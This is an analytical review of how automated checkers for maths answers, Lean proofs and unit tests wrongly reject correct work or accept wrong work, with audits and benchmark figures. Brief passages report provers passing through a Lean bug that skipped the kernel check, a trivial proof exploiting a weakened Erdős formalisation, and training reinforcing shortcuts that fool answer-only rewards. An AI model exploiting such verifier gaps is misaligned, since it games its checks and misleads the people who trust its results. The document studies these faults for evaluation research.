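The confusion began with the *TinyV* abstract, which describes the 38% as a share of all model-generated responses. Xin also cites another paper for false-negative rates near 38% and calls the rewriting audit's results a lower bound on those rates. That can't be right as stated, because one checker in the audit rejected 46.2% of the rewrites Xin scored it on, which is more than 38%. Gupta and Joshi report the number correctly. The confusion makes a large difference in practice. A model with a true accuracy of 86% would score about 77% if the checker rejected 10% of correct responses, and about 53% if it rejected 38%.

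The share also rises with the model's accuracy, as in the worked example with 1,000 responses, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean the checker is poor. Xu and colleagues found the highest share, more than half, in CN_K12, a set of Chinese school problems. Its answers may be unusually hard to check, or the model may have solved nearly all the problems and left few true errors to reject. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 16.4% of the model's answers marked wrong were actually correct, and they were rejected because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence checks failed. This lower share doesn't show that the study's checker was better than Prime Verifier.

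### What causes the rejections

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven categories and used Grok-3-mini to label each question that had at least one false rejection. Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. The examples in the table come from their list.

| Category | Reference | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 |
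| Formatting and syntax | (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) | (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) |
| Mathematical notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Some of these cases are easier for a developer to fix than others. A single rule can safely delete the plus sign before the infinity symbol. Ignoring the order of a list is safe only when the order does not matter to the question. Language is the hardest category, because an answer can be worded in endless ways. In one example, the reference answer is "Any odd number of participants" and the response is "odd".

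The 38.5% may include some answers that a stricter teacher would also have rejected. The decimal 85.71, for example, is wrong if the question asks for an exact value. Math-Verify also rejects certain inequalities by design, to discourage copying, and Xu and colleagues would count some of these rejections as false.

### Rewriting the reference answer

An audit of real responses needs a person or a model to judge which ones are correct. Xin avoided this by testing the checkers on answers that were correct by construction. The method, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, rewrites a reference answer by a rule that can't change its meaning, such as replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction in a larger size. The checker then compares the rewritten answer with the original, and any rejection is an error.

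Hugging Face had found that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and Xin audited four checkers to learn which forms of answer made up the other 6%. The audit used 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers, so Xin wrote the other 2,000 in standard MATH forms. Forty-three rewriting rules in 14 groups produced 307,420 verdicts across the four checkers. The checkers were a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, a three-stage cascade like the one in the pseudocode above, and Math-Verify in two settings, LaTeX-only and plain-expression.

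Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting within its stated scope, so a checker not meant to compare sets was not penalised for failing to do so. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The scoring rule excluded 2,696 of the 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites for the string normaliser and 8,313 for the plain-expression setting, so this range does not compare checkers on identical inputs, although Xin describes it that way. Xin also reports the verdicts on the excluded rewrites, so acceptance can be calculated over the full set. The table shows the results beside Xin's own scores.

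| Checker | Xin's score | Acceptance on all 31,266 rewrites | Xin's score without the synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 41.7% | 57.5% |

On the full set, the string normaliser no longer leads and is level with the cascade. Their ranking also reverses when the synthetic answers are excluded, although Xin writes that the order stays the same. The large differences between checkers remain, but the audit does not establish that string matching is the most reliable method.

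The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and all of its errors were rejections of correct answers. The cascade's failures on the rewrites were all missing verdicts, though it also accepted some whole numbers that were off by one. About two thirds of its 3,967 missing verdicts were for sets and unreduced fractions, which its parser could not read. The normaliser rejected all of those rewrites. The cascade therefore needs a better parser, and the normaliser needs rules for comparing values.

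### Two settings of one library

Xin concludes from the 49.9% disagreement between the two Math-Verify settings that a benchmark score depends on how the developer configured the checker, and recommends that papers report the checker's name, version and settings. The recommendation is sound, but the 49.9% overstates the problem for anyone who uses the library as intended, because each setting covers a different kind of text. The acceptance rates above imply that about 44% of the rewrites passed only under the LaTeX setting and about 6% passed only under the plain-expression setting. A checker that accepted an answer whenever either setting did would have accepted about 86%.

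That combination is close to how people normally use Math-Verify. Xin calls the LaTeX-only setting the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default extracts both LaTeX and plain expressions. Hugging Face also recommends using both for model responses. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, part of a training library, and NeMo Gym both follow this advice. Neither of the two settings in the audit matches this setup.

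### Whitespace and the 93% figure

Xin's audit attributes 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting to whitespace and punctuation. A trailing period or line break was enough to make it reject an answer it would otherwise accept. Xin therefore argues that simple text cleaning would remove most of the errors, and that the usual explanation, difficulty in parsing LaTeX, is wrong.

The 93% share of failures caused by whitespace and punctuation depends heavily on the mix of tests. These variants made up 15,704 of the 31,266 trials, or about half. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of them and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, of which there were only 634. It rejected 18.7% of the rewrites that changed delimiters and almost nothing in the other groups. If every group had contained the same number of trials, whitespace and punctuation would have caused about 40% of the failures, and sets about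 another 40%. The share in real use depends on how often models write each form, and Xin acknowledges that real responses do not contain the variants in equal proportions.

It is also unclear whether the program received the test pairs as Xin prints them, without the dollar signs or box that Math-Verify's LaTeX setting normally needs. Hugging Face warns that the library will extract nothing from a bare `x = 1`, but a simple fraction is one of the few things it can read without dollar signs or a box. In one printed example, the library accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same text followed by a period. If the program received the strings as printed, the test measured how well the library reads these exceptions when a period is added. In the documented form, the period would normally come after the closing dollar sign, outside the text the library reads.

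The results for boxed answers do not fully fit this explanation, because the LaTeX setting accepted only 75.1% of them in the audit even though a box is a recognised environment. The reference answers may also have lacked an environment, in which case the library could not always read them. NeMo Gym avoids this problem by boxing the reference before parsing it. The 37.2% rejection rate is weak evidence about how Math-Verify treats properly formatted responses until someone repeats the audit with both answers in the documented form.

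Simple cleaning still helps. The string normaliser rejected only 4.4% of the same 15,704 whitespace and punctuation variants. In *TinyV*, where the rejected answers came from a real model, formatting was the second most common cause of false rejection, after language.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

False rejections have changed published rankings. From June 2024, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, then a popular comparison of openly available models, included MATH-Hard, a test made up of 1,324 of the hardest questions from MATH. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to end its answer with the same phrase they used: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The evaluation program looked for that phrase, parsed the answer with SymPy and compared it with the reference. If a model solved the problem but ended with "So it's 1/9", the program found no answer and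 gave no credit.

Users noticed that Qwen models scored far below their developers' published results. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the old program with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, which the old program could not read.

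The gains also varied by subject. Algebra scores rose by an average of 8.27 points and prealgebra by 6.93, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on these subsets. Hugging Face attributes this to Math-Verify's better handling of matrices and of questions with several solutions, whose answers are often sets. NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top places on MATH-Hard, followed by Qwen derivatives. On the overall leaderboard, which combined MATH-Hard with other tests, the top four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

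The old checker's errors were systematic and most affected models trained to use a different format. Before February 2025, a model's mathematics score therefore partly measured how well it copied the expected phrase. False acceptances by the new checker, Math-Verify, are unlikely to explain most of the gain in scores, because its precision was about 99% in the audit by Huang and colleagues.

Comparisons between other checkers tend to show smaller differences. Hugging Face's documentation lists MATH scores of 8.0% with the lm-evaluation-harness, 12.9% with Qwen's checker and 13.3% with Math-Verify. Most of the increase came from replacing the harness. Qwen's checker and Math-Verify, which both parse LaTeX well, produced similar scores, and their recall was also similar in the table above.

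### Checker errors in 2026 evaluations

Researchers were still finding false rejections on standard benchmarks in 2026. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes a manual review of two graders on MATH-500. Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`, and both graders rejected "C" when the reference was `\text{(C)}`. The paper concludes that rules can never cover every format. The fraction's rejection more likely came from a configuration that did not read it as LaTeX than from this limit. In Xin's audit, the LaTeX setting of Math-Verify accepted all 4,146 rewrites of this kind, while the plain-expression setting rejected 93.8% of them.

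Some researchers, including Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, now propose replacing symbolic comparison with a language model. Tests of such graders on equivalent answers can be very small. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a grader based on the open model gpt-oss-20b on 114 constructed cases from MATH-500, and the grader rejected no correct answers. But only 18 of those cases were variants in notation or whitespace. With no failures in 18 trials, the true rejection rate on such variants could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence, which is no better than the rate for rule-based checkers.

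A larger evaluation shows how false rejections can inflate a research finding. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can solve every step of a problem can also solve the whole. It tested six models on 354 problems and graded every answer with a symbolic checker that uses Math-Verify. A problem counted as a "composition gap" if the model solved each tested step separately but failed the full problem in all 24 attempts, including attempts where the prompt supplied the steps and their answers. Models showed this gap on 33% to 48% of the problems. When the paper excluded problems where a language model had flagged a grading or formatting error, the range fell to 24% to 37%. The gap was still the largest category of failure for every model.

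Independent errors are unlikely to have produced so large a change. If a checker had a 10% chance of rejecting each correct response, it might make a problem that the model solved once in 24 attempts appear unsolved. If the model solved it eight times, the chance that the checker would reject all eight is one in 100 million. More likely, a reference answer in an awkward form caused the checker to reject every correct response to the same question.

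Gupta and Joshi cite a direct measurement of this clustering. Across eight responses to the same question, a verifier's errors had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always occur together. Part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the questions. But to the extent that errors cluster, sampling more responses does not average them out, and a model in training may receive no reward for a question however often it answers correctly.

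## When do answer checkers accept wrong answers or wrong reasoning?

Answer checkers accept a wrong answer when the comparison is too loose, when the reference answer is wrong, or when the check covers only part of what the question asks. A checker that checks only the final answer will also accept a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning. False acceptances cluster in particular kinds of question, so a checker with an average precision of 99% can be much less precise on those kinds.

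### Tolerances that grow with the answer

The three-stage cascade that Xin audited treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of their size. The permitted error therefore grows with the answer. If the reference answer is 500, the cascade allows an error of 0.05 and rejects 501. If the reference is 10,000, it allows an error of 1 and accepts 10,001. If the reference is 1,000,000, it accepts every whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

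Xin tested this by changing whole-number reference answers by one. The cascade returned a verdict on 1,287 of these wrong answers. It rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more, while the other three checkers rejected every one. The cascade's overall false positive rate was 16.0%, but the rate was 0% for references below 10,000 and 100% for the rest. Testing the cascade on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) would not reveal the fault, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

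Tests on correct answers would not reveal it either, because a loose tolerance can only help a checker accept equivalent pairs. The same cascade made no errors on the equivalent pairs it judged.

High precision hides the threshold in a similar way. Suppose the cascade judges 600 correct responses and 400 wrong ones, and only five of the wrong ones miss a large whole number by one. If it accepts those five and all the correct responses, its precision is 600/605, or 99.2%. Yet it also accepts 10,006 and 10,008 as the smallest prime above 10,000, which is 10,007. A developer has to group the errors by the size of the reference answer to find the fault.

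A smaller relative tolerance still accepts off-by-one answers, but only when the numbers are larger. With the one-millionth tolerance in NVIDIA's example code, they start to pass at about 1,000,000. Whole-number answers to counting and number-theory questions need an exact comparison, and relative tolerances are better kept for measured or rounded quantities.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer makes a checker reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Someone has 28 cookies divided equally among 14 bags, and the task is to find the number of bags. The reference answer is 2, the number of cookies per bag, so a checker that uses it rejects 14 and accepts 2.

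To find such faults, Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer was marked wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) used a similar method on 1,000 GSM8K questions, but looked for disagreements between the reference and only one model, OpenAI's o3.

| Dataset | Audit | Questions | Wrong reference | Badly posed question |
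|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 1 | 26 |
| GSM8K | *KisMATH* | 1,000 | 11 | 9 |
| SVAMP | Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 3 | 27 |
| MultiArith | Vendrow and colleagues | 174 | 3 | 3 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | Vendrow and colleagues | 270 | 0 | 2 |

Wrong references are uncommon, at under 2% in every row. The two GSM8K audits differ mainly in how many questions they call badly posed, 8.7% against 0.9%. Some of that gap comes from using several models, which flags more questions for inspection, and some probably comes from a stricter standard. One question that Vendrow and colleagues removed begins with ten stalls of cows and later mentions twenty, and a lenient reader might have kept it. (Their introduction puts the error rate for GSM8K at 5%, but their own counts come to 9%.)

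Both audits give lower bounds, because neither method can find a wrong reference that the models agree with. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier revision had missed. Many of the faulty answer keys treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear. For example, a $1,000 machine that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $810 after two years, but a linear calculation gives $800. A model that makes the same mistake as the key's writer gets full credit, and would be rewarded for it in training.

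If 1.1% of reference answers are wrong, a perfect model can score at most 98.9%. This limit matters only for very strong models, which are now usual on GSM8K. Vendrow and colleagues found more faulty questions in GSM8K and SVAMP than the number of errors reported for the leading models of early 2025, so a small gap between two such models could come entirely from how they handled the faulty questions. Labels on individual steps can be wrong much more often than final answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions.

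### Checks that cover only part of the answer

A program can sometimes check an answer by substituting it into the equation, without a reference answer. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system that proposed a = 2 for a problem whose full answer was {0, 2}, and the check passed because 2 satisfied the condition. Similarly, substituting 2 into a² = 2a gives 2² = 2 × 2, which is true but doesn't show that 0 is also a solution.

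Substitution shows that each proposed value is a solution, but not that the list includes every solution, which the question also requires. Yin calls this gap a "completeness blind spot", where "completeness" refers to the solution set. It is a soundness failure because the verifier accepts a wrong response.

Substituting answers into the original equation catches false solutions but not missing ones. For example, squaring both sides of √x = x − 2 gives x = 1 and x = 4, and substitution shows that 1 is not a solution. To catch missing solutions, Yin's program solves the equation itself and compares its solution set with the submitted one, so it rejects {2} if the full set is {0, 2}. This works only where the solver is guaranteed to find every solution. Yin gives the example of polynomial equations of degree four or less with real coefficients.

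Checks at sample points can also accept false claims. The expression (x − 1)(x − 1.02) is negative only between 1 and 1.02, so a program that evaluates it at multiples of 0.1 would accept the false claim that it is never negative. Yin's conclusion that sampling can never prove a claim for all values, however dense the sample, holds for inequalities and for general functions. It is too strong for equality between polynomials in one variable, since two of degree d or less are equal if they agree exactly at d + 1 points. In one run of 20 problems, Yin's sampling check passed three wrong answers, each time because the sample missed the relevant value or gap.

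These experiments don't show how often strong models leave out solutions. The language model alone answered all of the same 20 problems correctly in each of three runs. The full system, which split each problem into parts and verified them, scored 16, 15 and 13.

### Lucky guesses

When the set of possible answers is small, a model can reach the right one by chance. Suppose the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely integers, as on an idealised AIME question, and a model makes 64 independent random guesses. The chance that at least one is right is

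1 − (1 − 1/1,000)⁶⁴ ≈ 6.2%

With 1,024 guesses, the chance of hitting the right answer at least once is about 64%, so pure guessing would "solve" about 19 questions on a 30-question exam. Models can often do better than uniform guessing. If a model can narrow the answer to 20 equally likely candidates, 64 guesses will include the right one 96% of the time.

This matters for Pass@K, a common measure of the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. Some researchers had found that models trained with RLVR beat the original base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model catches up or overtakes them when K is large. They concluded that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

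Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that many of the base model's late successes are lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response as a success only if the answer is right and a judge also finds the reasoning ("chain of thought", or CoT) correct. If a model produces n responses to a question, of which a have the right answer and b also have correct reasoning, the two estimates are

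Pass@K = 1 − C(n − a, K) / C(n, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − b, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K responses from n. If 4 of 16 responses have the right answer but only one of those reasons correctly, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on 17,000 problems with integer answers. The base model caught up on Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed clearly higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which the base model could not have memorised because the exam appeared after its training data ended. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions and free-form answers.

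The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that assessed each response several times. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some cases in which the base model had a few right answers but the judge rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. That check supports the claim that the base model made lucky guesses, but it is less informative about whether the judge was too lenient with the trained model. They acknowledge that their results could also mean the trained model had learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge could find no error.

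### Rewarding the answer can still improve the reasoning

A verifier that ignores reasoning may still be good enough for training. Wen and colleagues prove that, in GRPO, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one. They assume that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and that the groups of responses are large.

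Suppose that 30% of the responses to a question reason correctly, and that 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the responses that reason incorrectly. The verifier then accepts 34% of all responses. The average advantage is +1.18 for correct reasoning and −0.51 for incorrect reasoning, so training favours correct reasoning on average. However, a response that reaches the right answer through incorrect reasoning still receives +1.39, the same as one that reaches it through correct reasoning. If a faulty shortcut gives the right answer more reliably than a genuine attempt to solve the problem, training reinforces the shortcut.

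The experiments partly support the theorem. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, reasoning improved from the early steps, even though the reward depended only on the answers. After 400 steps, however, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, and for the median question only about 70% of those correct answers had correct reasoning. Groups in which every answer is right produce no update, so the reward cannot correct the faulty reasoning in the remaining 30%.

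Another of their experiments relies less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate reasoning collected at different stages of the RLVR run, then measured the copies' accuracy on the AIME with single attempts, where lucky guesses are rare. Copies trained on reasoning from later stages were more accurate, and those trained on the final model's reasoning nearly matched its accuracy. This held even for responses in which the judge had found errors. Later responses were evidently more useful for training, but they may still contain invalid steps.

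### Grading the whole solution

The alternative is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* for 382 competition problems with final answers. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first checked whether the answer matched the reference. It then checked whether each step of the written solution followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact, to remove solutions that were incomplete or reached the right answer by luck. They chose problems with known answers because these make solutions easier for the model to judge.

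This two-stage filter made 13 errors on 200 randomly chosen solutions (93.5% accuracy) when compared with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, with people settling the disagreements. Any mistake that both models made would have gone unnoticed. The rules for comparing final answers discussed earlier have similar or lower error rates, so adding the second check helps only where faulty reasoning behind right answers is common enough to outweigh the judge's own mistakes.

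### Formal proofs and the statements they prove

Proof assistants check reasoning without relying on a judge's opinion. Lean, the one most used in AI research, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A lucky guess cannot pass, because the proof must contain the whole argument. But the kernel checks a proof only against a formal statement, which a person or a model must first translate from the original problem.

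A small error in translating a theorem into Lean can make it false. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but no prover could prove it.

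Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* and found translation faults that led to both false positives and false negatives.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and for when equality holds, but the formal version has only the inequality | Easier than intended |
| Contradictory assumptions | A condition that no sequence could satisfy | Any conclusion follows |
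| Default values | Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, and 2/0 as 0 | May be false, trivial or unaffected |
| Assumed result | The file declares a claim as an axiom | A prover can cite the claim instead of proving it |
| Error in the source | The original problem swaps two variables in its formula | No faithful translation can be proved |

Their automatic tools produced 4,833 findings in 13 versions of five benchmarks, which together contain about 10,000 problems. This is not an error rate, because several versions share the same problems and most findings are warnings, such as a division where the tool could not confirm that the divisor is never zero. For 398 findings, the tools produced a certificate that Lean can check, such as a counterexample. Half of these, 199, were axioms in ProverBench. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 certified faults among its 5,560 problems.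 The certified faults are a minimum, because the tools can't detect a statement that is true and provable but different from the one intended.

Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. But repairing ProofNet statements that were weaker than the original problems lowered the provers' scores. Since the two effects partly cancel, a plausible overall score does not show that the statements are right.

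The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even when no proof had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The Lean community has since released comparator, a program that permits only a conservative set of axioms and blocks commands that bypass the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend making checks as strict as possible when training a prover on Lean's results.

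### Checking AI-written proofs in 2026

Lean is especially valuable for open problems, which have no reference answer. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an AI agent that settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem, by writing proofs and checking them in Lean. But an open problem also gives the prover an incentive to find any gap in the problem's translation into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that another system, Aristotle, solved Erdős problem 124 with a trivial proof because the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, which nobody had noticed until then.

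Xena advises readers to compare the formal statement with the paper's theorem before giving any weight to a Lean proof, and then to compile the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the same paper.

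Comparing statements is easy when they rest on well-tested definitions. Naru News' *What is a formal proof?* reports that Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns only where the zeta function equals zero, and experts can inspect such a statement directly. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently needs more than 10,000 lines of new code, because Lean's main library lacks some of the definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Compiling can also require a powerful computer. Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check Anthropic's 13 million lines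 on Fermat's Last Theorem.

Careful human review can miss errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 formal statements that people wrote and reviewed by hand, then audited several times with leading AI models. The audits found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven others, the published Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed all of these before release and has found no further mistakes since. AI review is therefore a useful addition to expert review, though it cannot guarantee that no errors remain.

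Proof assistants also accept many unfaithful translations when a language model writes them. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) measured separately whether a proof assistant accepted each translation and whether the translation kept the original meaning. With one standard method of repeated revision, Lean accepted 95.9% of the translations of competition problems from the miniF2F set, but only 75.0% were both accepted and faithful. So about a fifth of the accepted translations had changed the meaning. The same language model wrote the translations and judged their faithfulness, which may have made it lenient.

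When a formal statement is faithful, a checked proof of it establishes the theorem but does not confirm the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not follow the argument in the accompanying text. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean contributions to an online platform, describes a mismatch that does affect the result. The source's construction depended on five unproven assumptions, but the formal target it was meant to settle had none, so a proof of the conditional result could pass Lean's kernel and still leave that target open.

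## What do unit tests miss, and which correct programs do they reject?

Unit tests miss bugs that their inputs don't trigger, and they reject correct programs when they check for something the task didn't specify. In recent audits of programming-contest problems, about 2% to 7% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. In two widely used software-repair benchmarks, roughly a quarter to a third of the tasks appear to have tests that would reject some correct fixes.

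### A check on finitely many inputs

A proof in Lean can establish that a program is correct for every input, whereas a suite of k unit tests covers at most k inputs. If all the expected results are right, a correct program will pass the tests, but a program that passes may still be incorrect.

Suppose the task is to compute the least common multiple of two positive whole numbers, which is the smallest positive number that both of them divide. A model submits this program:

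```
def lcm(a, b):
    return a * b
```

| Test | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lcm(2, 3) | 6 | 6 | pass |
| lcm(4, 5) | 20 | 20 | pass |
| lcm(1, 7) | 7 | 7 | pass |
| lcm(4, 6) | 12 | 24 | fail |

A verifier with only the first three tests accepts the program. The product of two numbers is their least common multiple only if they have no common factor above 1, which is true of the first three pairs. If both numbers are chosen at random from a large range, the program is wrong about 39.2% of the time.

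If a wrong program fails on a fraction q of all inputs, and each test uses an independent random input, the probability that k tests all miss the bug is

P(all k tests pass) = (1 − q)ᵏ

For the program above, three random tests would miss the bug 22% of the time. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, three tests miss it 97% of the time and 105 tests miss it 35% of the time. Reducing that probability below 1% takes 459 tests. MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems that developers also use for training, has three tests per problem. The largest suite in HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, has 105 tests, but only four of its 164 tasks, including one to add two numbers, have more than 100.

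Test writers choose inputs deliberately rather than drawing them independently at random. A good writer first tries zero, an empty list or the largest permitted number, which catches bugs that random inputs would almost never trigger. But a writer can also choose several inputs that all miss the same bug, like the first three pairs in the table.

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of test inputs matters. Its suites contained 20 random inputs, 20 adversarial ones, such as inputs of extreme size, and 10 small but tricky corner cases. Leaving out the random inputs raised the pass rate of OpenAI's o4-mini by 2.5 percentage points, leaving out the adversarial ones by 6.6, and leaving out the corner cases by 10.2. For Claude Sonnet 4, the adversarial inputs mattered most (13.1 points, against 5.1 for the corner cases). The number of tests is therefore little guide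 to a suite's quality unless one also knows how its inputs were chosen and what mistakes the model tends to make.

### EvalPlus and the limits of coverage

In 2023 HumanEval was a standard measure of coding ability, with an average of 9.6 tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised the average to 764.1 with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT read each task's reference solution and wrote about 30 inputs. A program then varied these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating a list item, and ran the reference solution on them to get the expected outputs.

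GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the larger suite. Of the 145 programs that passed the original tests, 20 (14%) failed the larger suite. If the added tests are correct, GPT-4 wrote at least 39 wrong programs and the original tests accepted at least 20 of them, a false positive rate of at least 51%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the larger suite.

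One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The original test inputs did not expose the mistake, but using the list 6, 8, 1 as both inputs did.

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests execute. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works by selecting small sets of tests to add to the original ones. One set had to execute the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite. Another, based on mutation testing, had to detect the same deliberate bugs, such as a "<" changed to "≤". A third had to catch the same wrong programs written by other models.

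| Tests chosen to | Average tests per task | GPT-4's pass rate | GPT-4's wrong programs caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original tests only) | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| execute the same branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| detect the same deliberate bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| do all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| (all generated tests) | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

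Tests chosen for branch coverage caught only a fifth of the wrong programs. A test can execute a faulty line with an input for which the line happens to work, and a single test of the least-common-multiple program executes all of its code. Choosing tests that caught real mistakes by other models worked much better, and about 14 tests chosen this way caught most of the wrong programs that 764 tests caught.

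### How often wrong programs pass

Harder problems had the same weakness. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced a DeepMind system for programming contests, reports that generated tests and filtering cut the estimated false positive rate of its dataset, CodeContests, from 62% to 4%. It warns that a dataset can have a high average number of tests per problem and still include problems with very few. It also notes that the false positive rate tends to be lower when fewer samples are drawn per problem, because resampling until a program passes also finds programs with bugs that the tests miss.

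In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran human submissions, already labelled correct or wrong, for 257 problems from CodeContests. The existing tests accepted a mean of 8.27% of the wrong submissions per problem, and adding generated tests reduced this to 2.11%. The median before the addition was only 0.60%, so a minority of problems accounted for most of the false acceptances. On one problem, the existing tests accepted 71% of 7,627 wrong submissions, and the larger suite still accepted 20%.

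Other audits measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision and so also depends on how good the programmers were. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can repair a program without rewriting it, takes some of its problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The team submitted to LeetCode, a programming site with fuller hidden tests, 216 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.7%. Experts who read 100 passing repairs found no errors.

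The paper cites a higher rate for LiveCodeBench programs written from scratch, 6.5% in a sample of 101. It suggests that the rate is lower for repairs because they start from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for new mistakes. Consistent with this, the four rejected repairs contained more unnecessary edits on average than the accepted ones.

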